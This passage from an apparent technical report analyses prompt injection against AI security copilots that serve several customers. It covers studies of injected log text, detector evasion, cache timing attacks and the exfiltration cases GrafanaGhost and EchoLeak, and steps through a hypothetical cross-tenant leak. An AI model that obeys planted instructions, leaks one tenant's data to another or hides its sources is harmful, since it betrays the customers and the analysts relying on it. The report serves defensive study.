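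An analyst can make an attack more or less likely to succeed without knowing it is under way. Nakajima connected four models to Velociraptor, a tool that collects forensic evidence from computers. The instruction in the scheduled task began with closing brackets so that the text after them would look separate from the tool's output. That text called for a report that the scan had found no threat. He tested four versions of the analyst's request 50 times each on every model, for a total of 800 trials.

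| Analyst's request | qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | gemini-2.5-flash | gemini-2.5-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set steps and JSON form | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

The first request set out steps and asked for the answer in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The casual one asked for a quick look and a sentence or so. Informality doesn't fully explain the results, since attacks on three of the four models succeeded less often with the casual request than with the brief review. But every attack on the qwen3 model failed under one wording and succeeded under two others, so it is risky to call any model simply vulnerable or safe.

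In the eSentire logs that Singh and colleagues analysed, SOC analysts mostly pasted in a command to have it explained or asked for help with a piece of writing. An open question with a free-text answer is the normal use of a copilot, but a vendor can place a stricter prompt around the question, so the analyst's wording doesn't fully determine the prompt the model receives.

The wording of the agent's prompt also made a large difference in *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a test of agents that debug cloud systems. Shah put 32 attack texts into cloud logs and similar records and ran each five times on eight models. When the prompt let the agent investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B carried out the injected command word for word in 86.2% of trials. When the prompt told the agent to report its findings without executing fixes, the rate fell to 30.0% for Llama and below 2% for every other model.

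That would probably do less against a leak, though it looks like an easy remedy. A copilot that reads A's report and describes it in an answer to B is investigating and reporting, as instructed, without executing a fix.

### Why a fixed format helped in one study and not in the other

Nakajima found that a strict output format cut the injection success rate to 0% on three models and 12% on the fourth, and recommends using one. Pandey and Bhujang also imposed a strict format, but injected text that claimed false authority still got 33% of attacks labelled benign, compared with 15% with tags alone.

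The results probably conflict largely because the attacks needed the model to write different things. Nakajima's attack required a particular sentence, which doesn't fit the JSON form. Pandey and Bhujang's attack required the word "benign", which was one of the permitted answers in their form. Restricting the format can stop a model from writing something the form has no place for, but it can't prevent a wrong answer that the form allows.

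Nakajima's first request differed from the others in content as well as format. It told the agent which steps to take and included a sample answer that already marked the task as suspicious, with reasons. A model that tended to copy the sample's verdict would have passed the test without being any better at ignoring injected text. The slides show no matching trials on a clean machine, which would have revealed whether the agent called everything suspicious. Nakajima attributes the result to the fixed objective as well as the format.

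Pandey and Bhujang applied the form after the model had generated its answer, so the model had already read the false claim. This explains why the form didn't help, but not why the rate rose from 15% to 33%. They suggest that a narrow choice of labels tips more decisions towards "benign". Alternatively, the step that forced an answer into a label may have turned some hedged answers into "benign". Neither study varied the format alone while keeping the model and attack the same, which would settle the question.

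The fields in a form affect leakage more than how strictly the form is enforced. A form with only a three-way verdict has no room for a domain from A's report, though the verdict could still reveal something. Nakajima's form includes a list of suspicious indicators, so one of A's private domains would fit there and the output would pass any format check.

### What filters catch

Filters that look for suspicious wording have mostly missed attacks in logs. Shah ran his 32 attack texts past commercial and open-source detectors. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier each caught one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. The same detectors recognised the texts when he removed the log formatting around them. Timestamps, service names and references to invented runbooks evidently make an instruction look like ordinary operations. Pasquini and colleagues also report that their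 texts got past Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

Gazani and colleagues compared two layers of defense on 20 attack texts. A rule-based filter in the SIEM caught 3. A second layer, which uses a language model to check each alert for injected instructions, caught 18. It stopped all three texts meant to send out alerts or reveal the system prompt, and missed one attempt to misuse a tool and one instruction override. Three attempts are far too few to establish a rate, but this is one of the few results on disclosure.

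*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes shortening and escaping the fields that outsiders write, and marking them as data in the prompt, but hasn't yet tested this. It also identifies a difficulty specific to security work, where suppressing the attacker's text means suppressing evidence. Pasquini and colleagues' defence removes user-written content from IT records, and they report that it blocked their attacks without affecting the agents' work. That was possible because such content plays a minor part in diagnosing IT faults, whereas in a SOC an odd user agent or a strange domain name may be the only evidence of an attack.

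Combining defences works better than relying on one. Karanjai and colleagues filtered the input, hardened the prompt and checked the output, which cut successful attacks by 90.4% and left 8.4% succeeding. The remaining risk depends on how many tries an attacker gets, and adding log entries takes him almost no effort. If each try had an independent 8.4% chance, 20 tries would give him an 83% chance of at least one success. In practice the tries wouldn't be independent, because a filter that stops a sentence once will probably stop it again. An attacker who varies his wording and waits for users to ask the copilot different questions would do better than one who repeats himself, but nobody has measured how much better.

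### Newer models

The models in these experiments are mostly small or old. Pandey and Bhujang tested only gpt-4o-mini, and the largest of Emerging Evaluations Project's models has nine billion parameters. Their results may be a poor guide to how a copilot built on a leading model of 2026 would behave. Older findings do go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published results that predicted direct commands would succeed 92% of the time when the task was labelling undefended logs, but the actual rate was 0%.

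Some SOCs still have reasons to use open-weight models, which an organisation can run on its own machines. Nakajima concentrated on these models because forensic data is sensitive and some investigations take place offline.

Shah's tests include newer models, and Anthropic's did best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never carried out an injected command word for word in 160 trials, which puts the true rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8.8%. But Sonnet ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text apparently still influenced it. Opus ran dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack trials and 18% of harmless ones, which suggests the injection had little to do with its readiness to run them.

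Tenet, by contrast, reports a 90% success rate for its Cloudflare attack against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the same Sonnet 4.6. Tenet hopes to persuade people that such attacks are serious, and SC Media's account doesn't give the number of trials. Even so, the difference from Shah's 0% is a reason not to quote one figure for a model, since the two tests used different injected texts, tools and agents.

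Tenet also got one agent to pass an injection on to another. An error-analysis agent from Sentry, a monitoring service, read a planted error and repeated the attacker's remedy as its own finding. A coding agent then accepted the finding and carried out the remedy. Security copilots increasingly divide an investigation among several agents, so a warning that log fields are untrusted may not protect an agent that receives only another agent's summary.

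*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison, though its agents do command-line computing tasks rather than SOC work. It tested 19 models, from gpt-4o-mini to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 56 attack scenarios. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded as judged by a language model, with rates for individual models from 3.2% to 41.9%. Automatic checks gave an average of 15.4%. A model's general ability was only weakly associated with its resistance to attack. In a subset of cases where attacks succeeded especially often, stronger instructions in the prompt reduced the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while separate safety classifiers left it at about 44%.

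*LivePI*, a benchmark that imitates a working deployment, found attack success rates between 10.7% and 29.6% for five recent models. Together, these tests suggest that newer models resist injections better than the small models in the log experiments but still follow some of them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already have successors, whose rates may be lower still. Those rates are probably not zero, since Nguyen and colleagues cite another test in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models, including frontier systems.

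### Wrong verdicts and disclosed records

Most of these experiments measure whether a model reports something false or runs a bad command. In a cross-tenant leak, the model discloses accurate information to the wrong people. None of these studies measured how often injected text made a copilot with access to two customers' data pass a record from one to the other.

Leaking A's report is harder in one respect than calling an attack benign, which only requires the model to mislabel text it already has. The model must first get the report into its context window, which may mean searching for it with a tool. Pandey and Bhujang deliberately left out agents that can run searches, and suspect that such systems are more exposed than the one they tested. Nakajima demonstrated disclosure by an agent with tools, getting the forensic agent to send sensitive data to an attacker-controlled service through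 a legitimate enrichment function. His 800 trials cover only the false "no threat" report, so he gives no success rate for disclosure.

A leak may be easier in another respect. The intruder already reads B's tickets, so he doesn't need to tell the copilot to send data to an unknown address, an instruction that looks suspicious and that developers train models to refuse. In his injected text he can ask for a fuller answer about the domain, including any earlier sightings, as a good analyst might. Shah found that GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five trials but followed one disguised as a routine procedure in all five. The disguised attack is closer to what the intruder would write. The flaws that researchers have found in commercial assistants are better evidence on disclosure, but many of those attacks did need to send data out.

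Pandey and Bhujang generated their logs from templates, and they acknowledge that truncation and vendor-specific fields in real logs could help or hinder an attack. Other work makes the use of artificial logs less of a concern, because LevelBlue's oversized usernames went through Windows' own logging, Tenet's text through Cloudflare's, and Nakajima's through a working forensic tool. It is still unclear how often injected text survives a large company's whole pipeline, which Seymour set out to measure.

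The experiments also understate what the attacker could do in this scenario, because most used a fixed set of texts and gave the attacker no chance to learn from failure. That is realistic for an outsider who plants a sentence in a log and never sees the copilot's answer. But the intruder at B can read the tickets the provider writes, and if they include some of the copilot's wording, he can see how his last attempt went and adjust the next one.

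## When a session can reach another tenant's data

Even if the model follows the text that the intruder planted in B's logs, that text carries no access rights of its own, and the systems that hold A's records check the rights of whoever sends a request. The attack can therefore expose A's report only by misusing rights that the session already has or through a fault in the software that should keep the tenants apart.

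The definition of a leak gives an exact condition for safety. D stands for every record within the copilot's reach, and V(x) for the tenants that may see record x. If

B ∈ V(x) for every x in D,

then no answer to B can leak anything, whatever the planted text asks for. This holds even for a model that obeys every injected instruction, which makes it a much firmer assurance than a low success rate in a test. But D has to include everything that can affect the answer, including earlier turns of the conversation, saved notes and whatever outside tools return.

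### The confused deputy

A program led to misuse its rights on someone else's behalf is usually called a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy's example was a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. It had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file in that directory. He had no right to write to it, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. The compiler was acting with both its own rights and the user's, and it had no way to determine which set applied to a given file name.

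Security Copilot runs queries under the user's identity, which Microsoft calls on-behalf-of authentication, so it has no permissions broader than the user's own for an analyst to use.

That protects A from a dishonest analyst who has no rights over A's data, but not from an attacker who misuses an honest analyst's rights to it. The attacker in the example wrote a log entry, and its text gets the same access the analyst has.

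Willison (2025) summarises a demonstration of this kind by the security firm Cato against Atlassian, which makes workplace software. An outsider submits a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee asks an AI tool to process it. The tool follows the instructions using the employee's access rights and puts internal data into the ticket. The attack requires no fault in Atlassian's access checks. The data leaves through a ticket that the attacker can already read, as it would at B.

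Hardy's remedy was to attach permission to each request, so that a program uses only the rights that came with that request. For a copilot, a question about B would carry permission to read only B's data. Each of the four paths below exists because some part of the system lacks that restriction.

### Delegated access to several customers

A provider's analyst can use Security Copilot on a customer's data in three ways. Azure Lighthouse gives the provider's staff rights over a customer's Azure resources, including Sentinel workspaces. GDAP (granular delegated admin privileges) gives them selected roles in the customer's tenant. The customer can also create guest accounts for individual analysts. Microsoft's June 2026 documentation explains how these differ.

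| | Azure Lighthouse | GDAP | Guest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the session runs | Provider's own portal | One customer's tenant | One customer's tenant |
| Sentinel plugin | Yes | No | If the customer has it |
| Defender XDR plugin | No | Yes | If the customer has it |
| Defender Threat Intelligence plugin | No | No | If the customer has it |
| Who pays for the copilot's capacity | Provider | Customer | Customer |

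Only Lighthouse clearly lets one session reach several customers' data. An analyst in the provider's portal can run prompts against any Sentinel workspace that her delegated rights cover. With GDAP or a guest account, she signs in to one customer's tenant and has to switch tenants to work on another.

Neither Lighthouse nor GDAP supports the Defender Threat Intelligence plugin. This gives A only limited protection, because the product mainly supplies Microsoft's own articles and profiles. A's private report would more likely be in a Sentinel workspace, and Lighthouse supports the Sentinel plugin.

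Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about GDAP. In the GDAP section, it suggests asking the copilot to list all Sentinel workspaces, including those delegated by customers, but its table rules out the Sentinel plugin under GDAP. The example probably belongs under Lighthouse, but a provider should test its own set-up before relying on either statement.

*How Granular Delegated Admin Privileges (GDAP) allows Sentinel customers to delegate access* (Basha, 2026) announced a Microsoft preview in April that extends GDAP to Sentinel data in the Defender portal. The customer invites the provider to ask for access, the provider requests specific permissions, and the customer approves them. The June documentation still lists the copilot's Sentinel plugin as unsupported under GDAP, so the preview may let an analyst open data that her copilot can't yet query. SecOpsLab's *Notes on multi-tenant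 Defender and Sentinel management*, written by a consultant, reports that none of his managed-provider customers used GDAP for security operations before the preview.

**Choosing the customer.** Microsoft says that once a provider has Lighthouse rights, its staff can work with a customer's workspaces just like their own. Security Copilot has a default workspace, and Microsoft advises users who want a different one to name it in the prompt. The wording of a prompt can therefore determine which customer's data is queried, and text planted in a log might be able to do the same. The software might choose the workspace from the analyst's question alone, before any log entry reaches the model. But it can call plugins again after the first results come back, when the intruder's text is already in the context window. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether text in a log can change the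 workspace used in a later call.

The intruder may not need a second query. Microsoft's guide to the Sentinel plugin says that once an analyst has narrowed the conversation to one incident, she can refer to it as "that incident" in later questions. This presumably works because the earlier turns are still in the copilot's input. If she investigates A's incident and then B's in the same session, A's details may still be in the input when the planted text arrives. The planted text then only has to include a request for them.

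A single query in Microsoft's search language can combine data from more than one customer. *Multi-workspace for Multi-tenant is now in Public Preview* (Simaya_Ouli, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Sentinel blog, shows a query that combines a table in one tenant's workspace with the same table in another's. The query works only where the analyst has Lighthouse rights. According to the post, data boundaries remain in place, meaning that the software doesn't copy one workspace's data into another. The analyst's results can still contain data from both tenants.

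By 2026, Microsoft had made some of this possible without Lighthouse. Its multitenant portal lets staff hunt for intruders across all their tenants at once, and they need Lighthouse only to query a tenant's secondary workspaces. That does not mean the copilot would write a cross-tenant query on its own. When Microsoft introduced Lighthouse support for the copilot, the copilot's functions ran on one customer's workspace at a time. In *Azure Lighthouse support for MSSP use of Security Copilot Sentinel scenarios*, vbeizer (2025) announced a plan to run them on several in parallel, so that one prompt could return answers from many tenants. This would be very useful to a provider, but it would also put A's data and B's logs in the same answer even if nothing had misdirected the copilot.

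If the provider imports A's report into A's Sentinel workspace as threat intelligence, Sentinel stores its contents in two database tables, one for indicators and one for context such as the group behind them. It stores all imported intelligence there, according to Microsoft's *Work with STIX objects and indicators to enhance threat intelligence*. An older table, ThreatIntelligenceIndicator, stopped receiving new data at the end of August 2025, according to neelam_n (2025) in *Table Talk*, and Microsoft scheduled its retirement for 31 May 2026.

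In May 2026, Microsoft's list of the tables that Security Copilot can query in advanced hunting, Microsoft's search tool for investigators, included the old table but neither of the new ones. Going by that list, the standard query feature can't read a report that A's team imported this spring. This looks more like an incomplete update than a decision to protect intelligence, so the limit may well be temporary.

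There are other ways to the same information:

- Detection rules compare indicators with a customer's logs and raise an alert when they match. The tables of alerts and incidents are on the supported list. If a rule at A matched one of the private domains on 3 March, the alert would normally contain the domain and the date.
- A provider can write its own plugin around a fixed query, and Microsoft lets such plugins run against Sentinel or its long-term data store. A plugin that reads the new tables would bring them within reach.
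- Microsoft runs a tool server through which AI agents can search Sentinel data. Microsoft states that its tool for analysing web addresses draws on the customer's own imported threat intelligence.

A session can therefore reach some imported intelligence by default, through the alerts that intelligence triggers, and all of it if the provider has added a plugin or agent for that purpose.

The simplest way to close this path is a separate sign-in for each customer, with a new session each time. The copilot then has no rights at A while it works for B. A provider that prefers Lighthouse can make rights temporary, so that an analyst has to activate her role at a customer before she uses it. This works only if she activates one role at a time, and on a busy shift she may well activate all thirty in the morning. An instruction planted at any one customer could then target the other 29, which makes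 30 × 29 = 870 possible routes from one customer to another.

A customer can also grant the provider less access. Microsoft advises customers to check which roles a request includes and to refuse requests from organisations they don't recognise, according to Entra Diff's *Cross-tenant delegated administration* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Customer A could approve a role for only one small team at the provider, which would keep its report away from everyone else there. But an analyst who can't see A's data also can't notice that A and B have the same intruder.

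### A shared intelligence index

A provider that has responded to hundreds of incidents will want to search them all at once. One way to do this is with a vector index. Software converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the analyst's question in the same way and returns the k passages (perhaps ten) whose lists are closest to the question's. The copilot then adds those passages to the prompt.

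If A's report and B's tickets are in the same index, similarity alone will cause a search to return them together. A question at B about the intruder's domain closely matches A's report on the same intruder. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in AI tool connections, cites a warning from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, that combining data with different access restrictions in one index can cause leaks. The usual precaution is a filter that limits each search to one tenant's records, and how well it protects them depends on who sets it.

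The weakest way to separate tenants is to tell the model in the prompt to use only B's records. All the passages still reach the model, so planted text only has to get it to ignore the instruction. In a second version, the model fills in the tenant's name when it calls the search tool. The database filters by that name correctly, but planted text can make the model enter a different one. The copilot then uses its own access to retrieve data for someone who lacks that access, the same kind of failure as the compiler's in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy".

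In the safe version, ordinary software takes the tenant from the signed-in session and adds it to every search, whatever the model has written. The survey recommends a similar design in which every request carries a token that identifies the tenant, and the retriever, the cache and every other component check it before returning any data. Planted text can then succeed only if the check has a bug or A's report is recorded under the wrong owner.

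A search can also leak information if it filters by permission after ranking. Suppose the software finds the ten closest passages among all tenants' records and then discards those that B may not see. If three belong to A, B's search returns only seven, and an observant user can infer that another tenant has relevant material. Noninterference forbids this kind of yes-or-no leak. Filtering before finding the ten closest passages avoids it, because A's records no longer affect the result.

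Giving each customer a separate index removes the need for a filter. For Sentinel, guidance on Microsoft's support site recommends a workspace for each customer, for reasons that include isolation, data ownership, compliance and billing. It lists a single shared workspace only as an alternative with important limitations. A provider can still pool some knowledge by keeping an additional index of public articles and summaries that the contributing customers have approved. Each customer's copilot would search that index and the customer's own. Someone has to decide what goes into the pooled index, and anything added by mistake would be available to every customer.

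### Shared caches and assistant memory

For every token, a language model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses in processing later tokens. Many servers store these in a key-value cache. When a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored numbers and starts its answer sooner. This avoids a lot of repeated work, because thousands of prompts may begin with the same standing instructions.

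*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how a server decides whether two prompts match. It divides the tokens into blocks of a fixed length L and computes a hash for each block, including the previous block's hash in the calculation:

h₀ = H(tokens 0 to L−1)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens jL to (j+1)L−1)

Nothing in either formula identifies the tenant, so identical openings give identical hashes across tenants. If A's analyst has recently sent a prompt and someone at another company sends one with the same opening, the second answer starts slightly sooner.

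An attacker can use that difference to test whether a given text is in the cache. *CachePrune* (2026) describes the attacker's view as a function R(p), which is 1 if prompt p reuses stored work and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's access and a way to observe the difference, such as the request's delay or the priority the server gives it.

In *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues used this single bit to recover whole prompts. Their attack, PromptPeek, reconstructs another user's prompt one token at a time. The attacker tries possible next tokens, keeps the one that matches and moves on. If he has 50 plausible choices for each of 16 tokens, he needs at most 50 × 16 = 800 attempts. If the server reveals a match only for a complete block of 16, he may have to guess all 16 together, from about 10²⁷ combinations.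 Block matching offers much less protection when he already knows the rest of the block and only needs to check one domain.

The intruder at B is poorly placed to make that check, though he knows his own domains and wants to learn which ones A has found. He has no account on the copilot, and text he plants in a log can't time the server's response. The match also has to start from the first token, so he would have to reproduce the standing instructions and everything that came before the domain in A's prompt. A more plausible attacker is another customer of the same AI service, who can send thousands of prompts and measure the delays.

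Unlike the other leaks, a timing leak leaves the text of B's answer the same with or without A's prompt, so the test on single answers misses it. Noninterference catches it only if out(u, w), the output that user u sees, includes the answer's arrival time.

The reliable remedy is to add a secret value for each tenant, called a salt, to the first hash:

h₀ = H(saltₜ, tokens 0 to L−1)

Each later hash depends on the one before it, so this one change separates the tenants' entire caches. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) points out that tenants can then no longer reuse each other's cache entries, and that the change only isolates accounts from one another. Under Lighthouse, the provider pays for the copilot's capacity and runs the sessions from its own tenant, so A's and B's prompts could share a salt if the AI service salted its cache by account. That would matter most where customers can send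 prompts to the provider's assistant themselves.

Several research groups have tried to keep some of the speed of cache sharing. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes storing private and shareable entries separately, and reports up to 2.66 times the throughput of stricter isolation. *CachePrune* shares only the parts of a prompt that it doesn't identify as sensitive. Both designs are hard to apply to threat intelligence, because software that classifies sensitivity from the text can't distinguish a private domain from a published one.

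The signal may still be detectable on a busy server. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) studies how competing requests make timing unreliable. But *Where the Savings Go* counts the server's processing steps instead of measuring elapsed time, which removes the effect of queues. Its method mainly requires that no other tenant's request arrive during the short window around the attacker's probe.

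**Stored answers and memory.** Some assistants also save text, which is a more direct danger. An answer cache reuses an earlier answer when a similar question comes in. If it files answers by question alone, B's question about a domain could return the answer A received, word for word. An assistant with memory saves notes from one session and loads them into later ones. If it files the notes by user, and an analyst works for A in the morning and B in the afternoon, it will load A's details into B's session.

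Neither case requires an attacker, but one could make the leak through memory more likely by planting text that prompts the copilot at B to recall earlier work on the same domain. Storing every memory entry under both the user and the tenant would keep A's material out of B's session. Turning memory off for staff who serve more than one customer would also prevent the leak, but they would have to explain each customer's network to the copilot again.

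### A shared tool server

Many assistants get their data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A company runs an MCP server that offers tools, such as task search, that any compatible AI application can call. One server may handle requests for thousands of customers, so it must identify which customer each request belongs to and return only that customer's data.

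Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. Customers who opted in could ask questions about their projects in plain English from other AI applications. On 4 June, Asana found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to MCP users at another. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to customers, writes that the bug seems to have been there since the launch.

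Asana took the server down to investigate and fixed the code. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's public status notices, describes the outage on 5 June as maintenance. The notices first mention a bug on 16 June, the day Asana wrote to customers who had used the server. Service resumed on 17 June.

The exposed data could include task details, project and team information, comments and uploaded files, within the limits of each user's permissions. Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). But Lyons, a reporter for The Register, noted that Asana's spokesperson didn't answer when the publication asked how many.

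Asana told customers, "This was not a result of a hack or malicious activity on our systems." There was no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Lyons found no details of the coding error in Asana's incident report, so explanations of the cause from outside the company are guesses.

Asana asked customers to review what they had received through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else, and it offered them logs of their own users' activity. It also reset every connection, so each customer had to reconnect by hand. Asana now runs a second version of the server, which requires users to sign in and authorise each application.

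Asana's users were asking ordinary questions, and the software returned data it should have withheld. The isolation fault exposed this data without any injected text. Injected text would make such a fault more useful to an attacker, who would no longer need an account on the server. A copilot that read instructions planted in a log entry could make the calls for the attacker and might keep trying until one returned data.

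A tool server can also allow a leak while working correctly. Microsoft's server for Sentinel includes a tool that lists every workspace available to the caller, and several of its other tools accept an optional workspace identifier to narrow a search. If an analyst has rights to both A and B, a check on her rights will approve a call to either. The server would need to identify the session's customer and refuse calls to any other. It should get the customer's identity from the signed-in session, because anything the model supplies could have come from the planted text.

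### The bank and the supplier, step by step

The following trace assumes that the provider uses Lighthouse and that its copilot can make a second query after reading the results of the first. It also assumes that a rule in A's workspace has matched one of the private domains and raised an alert.

1. The intruder's software on B's workstation contacts his domain. He has put an instruction in a field that B's systems log, and the connection raises an alert.
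2. The analyst sees the alert. She is signed in to the provider's portal with rights at both A and B, and she asks the copilot about the domain.
3. The copilot searches B's workspace. The matching log entries, including the planted instruction, enter the context window.
4. The model follows the instruction to include earlier sightings. The copilot lists the workspaces it can reach and chooses A's.
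5. Sentinel checks the analyst's rights at A. They are valid, so it runs the query.
6. A's alert comes back with the domain and a date in March.
7. The copilot tells the analyst that another customer saw the domain in March. The answer is still in the provider's console, so nothing has leaked yet.
8. She pastes the answer into B's ticket, and it becomes a leak.
9. The intruder opens the ticket with the account he has stolen. He learns that someone has found this domain, and he may guess who.

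Step 4 may not succeed, as published success rates for injected text show. Every other step is part of normal operation. The table shows where different designs would interrupt the sequence, including when the copilot gets A's data from a shared index or tool server.

| Design | Where it stops the leak | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sign-in and session for each customer | Step 4, because A's workspace is out of reach | No notes or earlier turns carry over |
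| Rights that the analyst activates for one customer at a time | Step 5 | Her role at A is inactive |
| Different analysts for A and B | Step 5 | Neither team has standing rights at both |
| Shared index with a filter set by the session | Step 5, because the search excludes A's records | A's records have the right owner |
| Shared index with a filter written by the model | Nowhere | |
| Tool server that checks only the analyst's rights | Nowhere | |
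| Tool server that ties each session to one customer | Step 5 | The server's check has no fault like Asana's |
| Cache with a salt for each tenant | Nowhere, because this leak doesn't use the cache | |
| Check on ownership labels before text enters a ticket | Step 8 | The label has stayed with the answer |

The designs that work at steps 4 and 5 do so no matter how persuasive the planted text is. But they also stop the analyst from asking whether the provider has seen this domain anywhere else, which is a legitimate question. A provider could let her ask it in a second session that can search every customer's data but never reads raw log fields and has no connection to the ticket system. The intruder's text would then have no easy way in. Boundaries between workspaces still wouldn't stop her from retyping what she learned there into B's ticket.

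## How data left other AI assistants without the user noticing

When the analyst pastes the copilot's answer into B's ticket, nothing on her screen suggests that she is giving away A's data. Researchers demonstrated similar leaks from commercial AI assistants in four sets of findings from 2025 and 2026. In each case, text from an attacker made the assistant give up private data, which went to a server outside the victim's organisation, and the researchers say the user would have noticed little or nothing. The intruder at B only needs the data to reach a ticket, so the route it took in each case matters as much as the fact that it leaked.

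### Ways out of a session

An output channel is any route that can carry information from the context window to a person or machine outside the session. The test for a leak is the same as for a console or a ticket, except that the possible readers include outsiders as well as tenants.

The simplest channel is the text of the answer. Only the person who asked the question reads it, so an answer in the provider's console reveals nothing to B. If B's own staff used a copilot that could reach A's records, the answer would be an immediate leak.

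An assistant can leak data through a saved document or ticket, which several people may read, some of them weeks later. In Cato's demonstration against Atlassian, an assistant copied internal data into a support ticket that the attacker could read. Vendors are making this channel easier to use. The AI assistant in Grafana, a tool many companies use to chart and search data about their computer systems, can now turn a running investigation into a shareable report with no rewriting, according to Help Net Security's *Grafana Assistant expands with AI agents for investigations, automation, and observability* (2026). That removes the step at which a person is most likely to notice a sentence that doesn't belong.

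The third kind of channel is a web request that the answer triggers. An answer can include an image by giving its web address. To display the image, the browser requests it from the server at that address, and the server can log the whole address. If the model has written private data into the address, whoever runs the server now has that data, even if the image never existed. One address can easily hold twenty domains of 20 characters each, or 400 characters in total. The browser makes the request automatically, so this works even if nobody reads the answer.

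### GrafanaGhost

The demonstration most like the copilot case targeted Grafana's assistant, which reads logs that outsiders can write to. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, published it in April 2026 as GrafanaGhost. The data at risk included financial metrics, infrastructure status and customer records.

Noma's attack, described in CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, starts with a specially built web address. Hidden instructions then tell the assistant to display an image from the attacker's server, with private data in the image's address. Grafana had protections against this, but a flaw in its check on image addresses let an external address pass as an internal one. The model refused the researchers' first attempts but complied once they found a keyword that made the instruction look legitimate.

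Grafana fixed the flaw in its image display soon after Noma reported it. The company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and it says no data leaked from its cloud service. Infosecurity Magazine's *GrafanaGhost Exploit Bypasses AI Guardrails for Silent Data Exfiltration* opens by stating that attackers had exploited the flaw, but nothing else in the article supports that claim, which looks like a misreading of Noma's research.

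Noma and Grafana disagree about what the user would have had to do for the attack to work. Noma claimed "automatic data exfiltration with zero user interaction", and its researchers said that "the victim would have no idea anything was wrong", as Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* reports. Joe McManus, Grafana's head of security, replied that the attack could succeed only if the user told the assistant several times to follow the planted instructions, and that the assistant would already have alerted the user to them. Noma answered that the attack took fewer than two steps and showed the user no warning, according to daily.dev's summary of a Dark Reading article.

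The claim of "zero user interaction" seems too strong. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* reports that the attack takes effect when a user interacts with a log entry, and Noma's own phrase "fewer than two steps" allows for one. But people use Grafana to open log entries, so an attack that needed only this would still be serious.

The two accounts of the warning are harder to reconcile. Both could be accurate if the companies tested different wordings, since wording made a large difference in Nakajima's trials. Nobody outside the two companies appears to have published a test, and each has a commercial interest in its own version. Bradley Smith of the security firm BeyondTrust, who had no part in the research, told SecurityWeek that the danger depended on how a customer had set up Grafana, including whether it restricted outgoing traffic.

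In a SOC, a copilot's warning that a log entry contained instructions would expose the attack and tell the analyst something useful about the intruder. She would have good reason to keep asking about that entry, though asking what an instruction means is different from telling the assistant to carry it out. If Noma is right, she would have had no such warning.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers have made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data in this way three times in about eighteen months. This assistant for office work is a separate product from Security Copilot, but it also works with the permissions of the person using it. Each attack therefore put much the same data at risk: the emails, calendar entries, files and other business data that the victim could open.

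| | EchoLeak (2025) | SearchLeak (June 2026) | ReLeak (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker's text was | In an email | In a link to Microsoft's own site | In an email |
| What the user did | Asked Copilot a question that retrieved the email | Clicked the link | Made a normal request that led Copilot to process the email |
| How the data left | Image address, relayed by a Microsoft service | Image address, relayed by Bing | Image address relayed by Bing, link in a saved file, or code that Copilot ran |
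| Known use by attackers | None | None at disclosure | None |

Aim Labs, which discovered EchoLeak, described it as the first "zero-click" vulnerability in a major AI application: the victim didn't have to click a link or open a file. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the attacker only had to send an email. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions, but it let through the email, whose instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.

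Copilot also had to retrieve the email. Aim Labs made it long and divided it into sections on different office topics, so that Copilot would retrieve some part of it for questions on many subjects. An intruder who writes to B's logs has less need to do this, because the analyst is already asking about the intruder's domain.

Anything in Copilot's context window could leak, including earlier turns of the conversation. Ravia's team also got Copilot to leave the malicious email out of its references by including an instruction never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons. An attacker could therefore hide the email from users who checked the references to see where an answer came from.

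Kundu writes in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft took nearly five months to fix it. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia believes customers couldn't have prevented the attack by changing their settings, and writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

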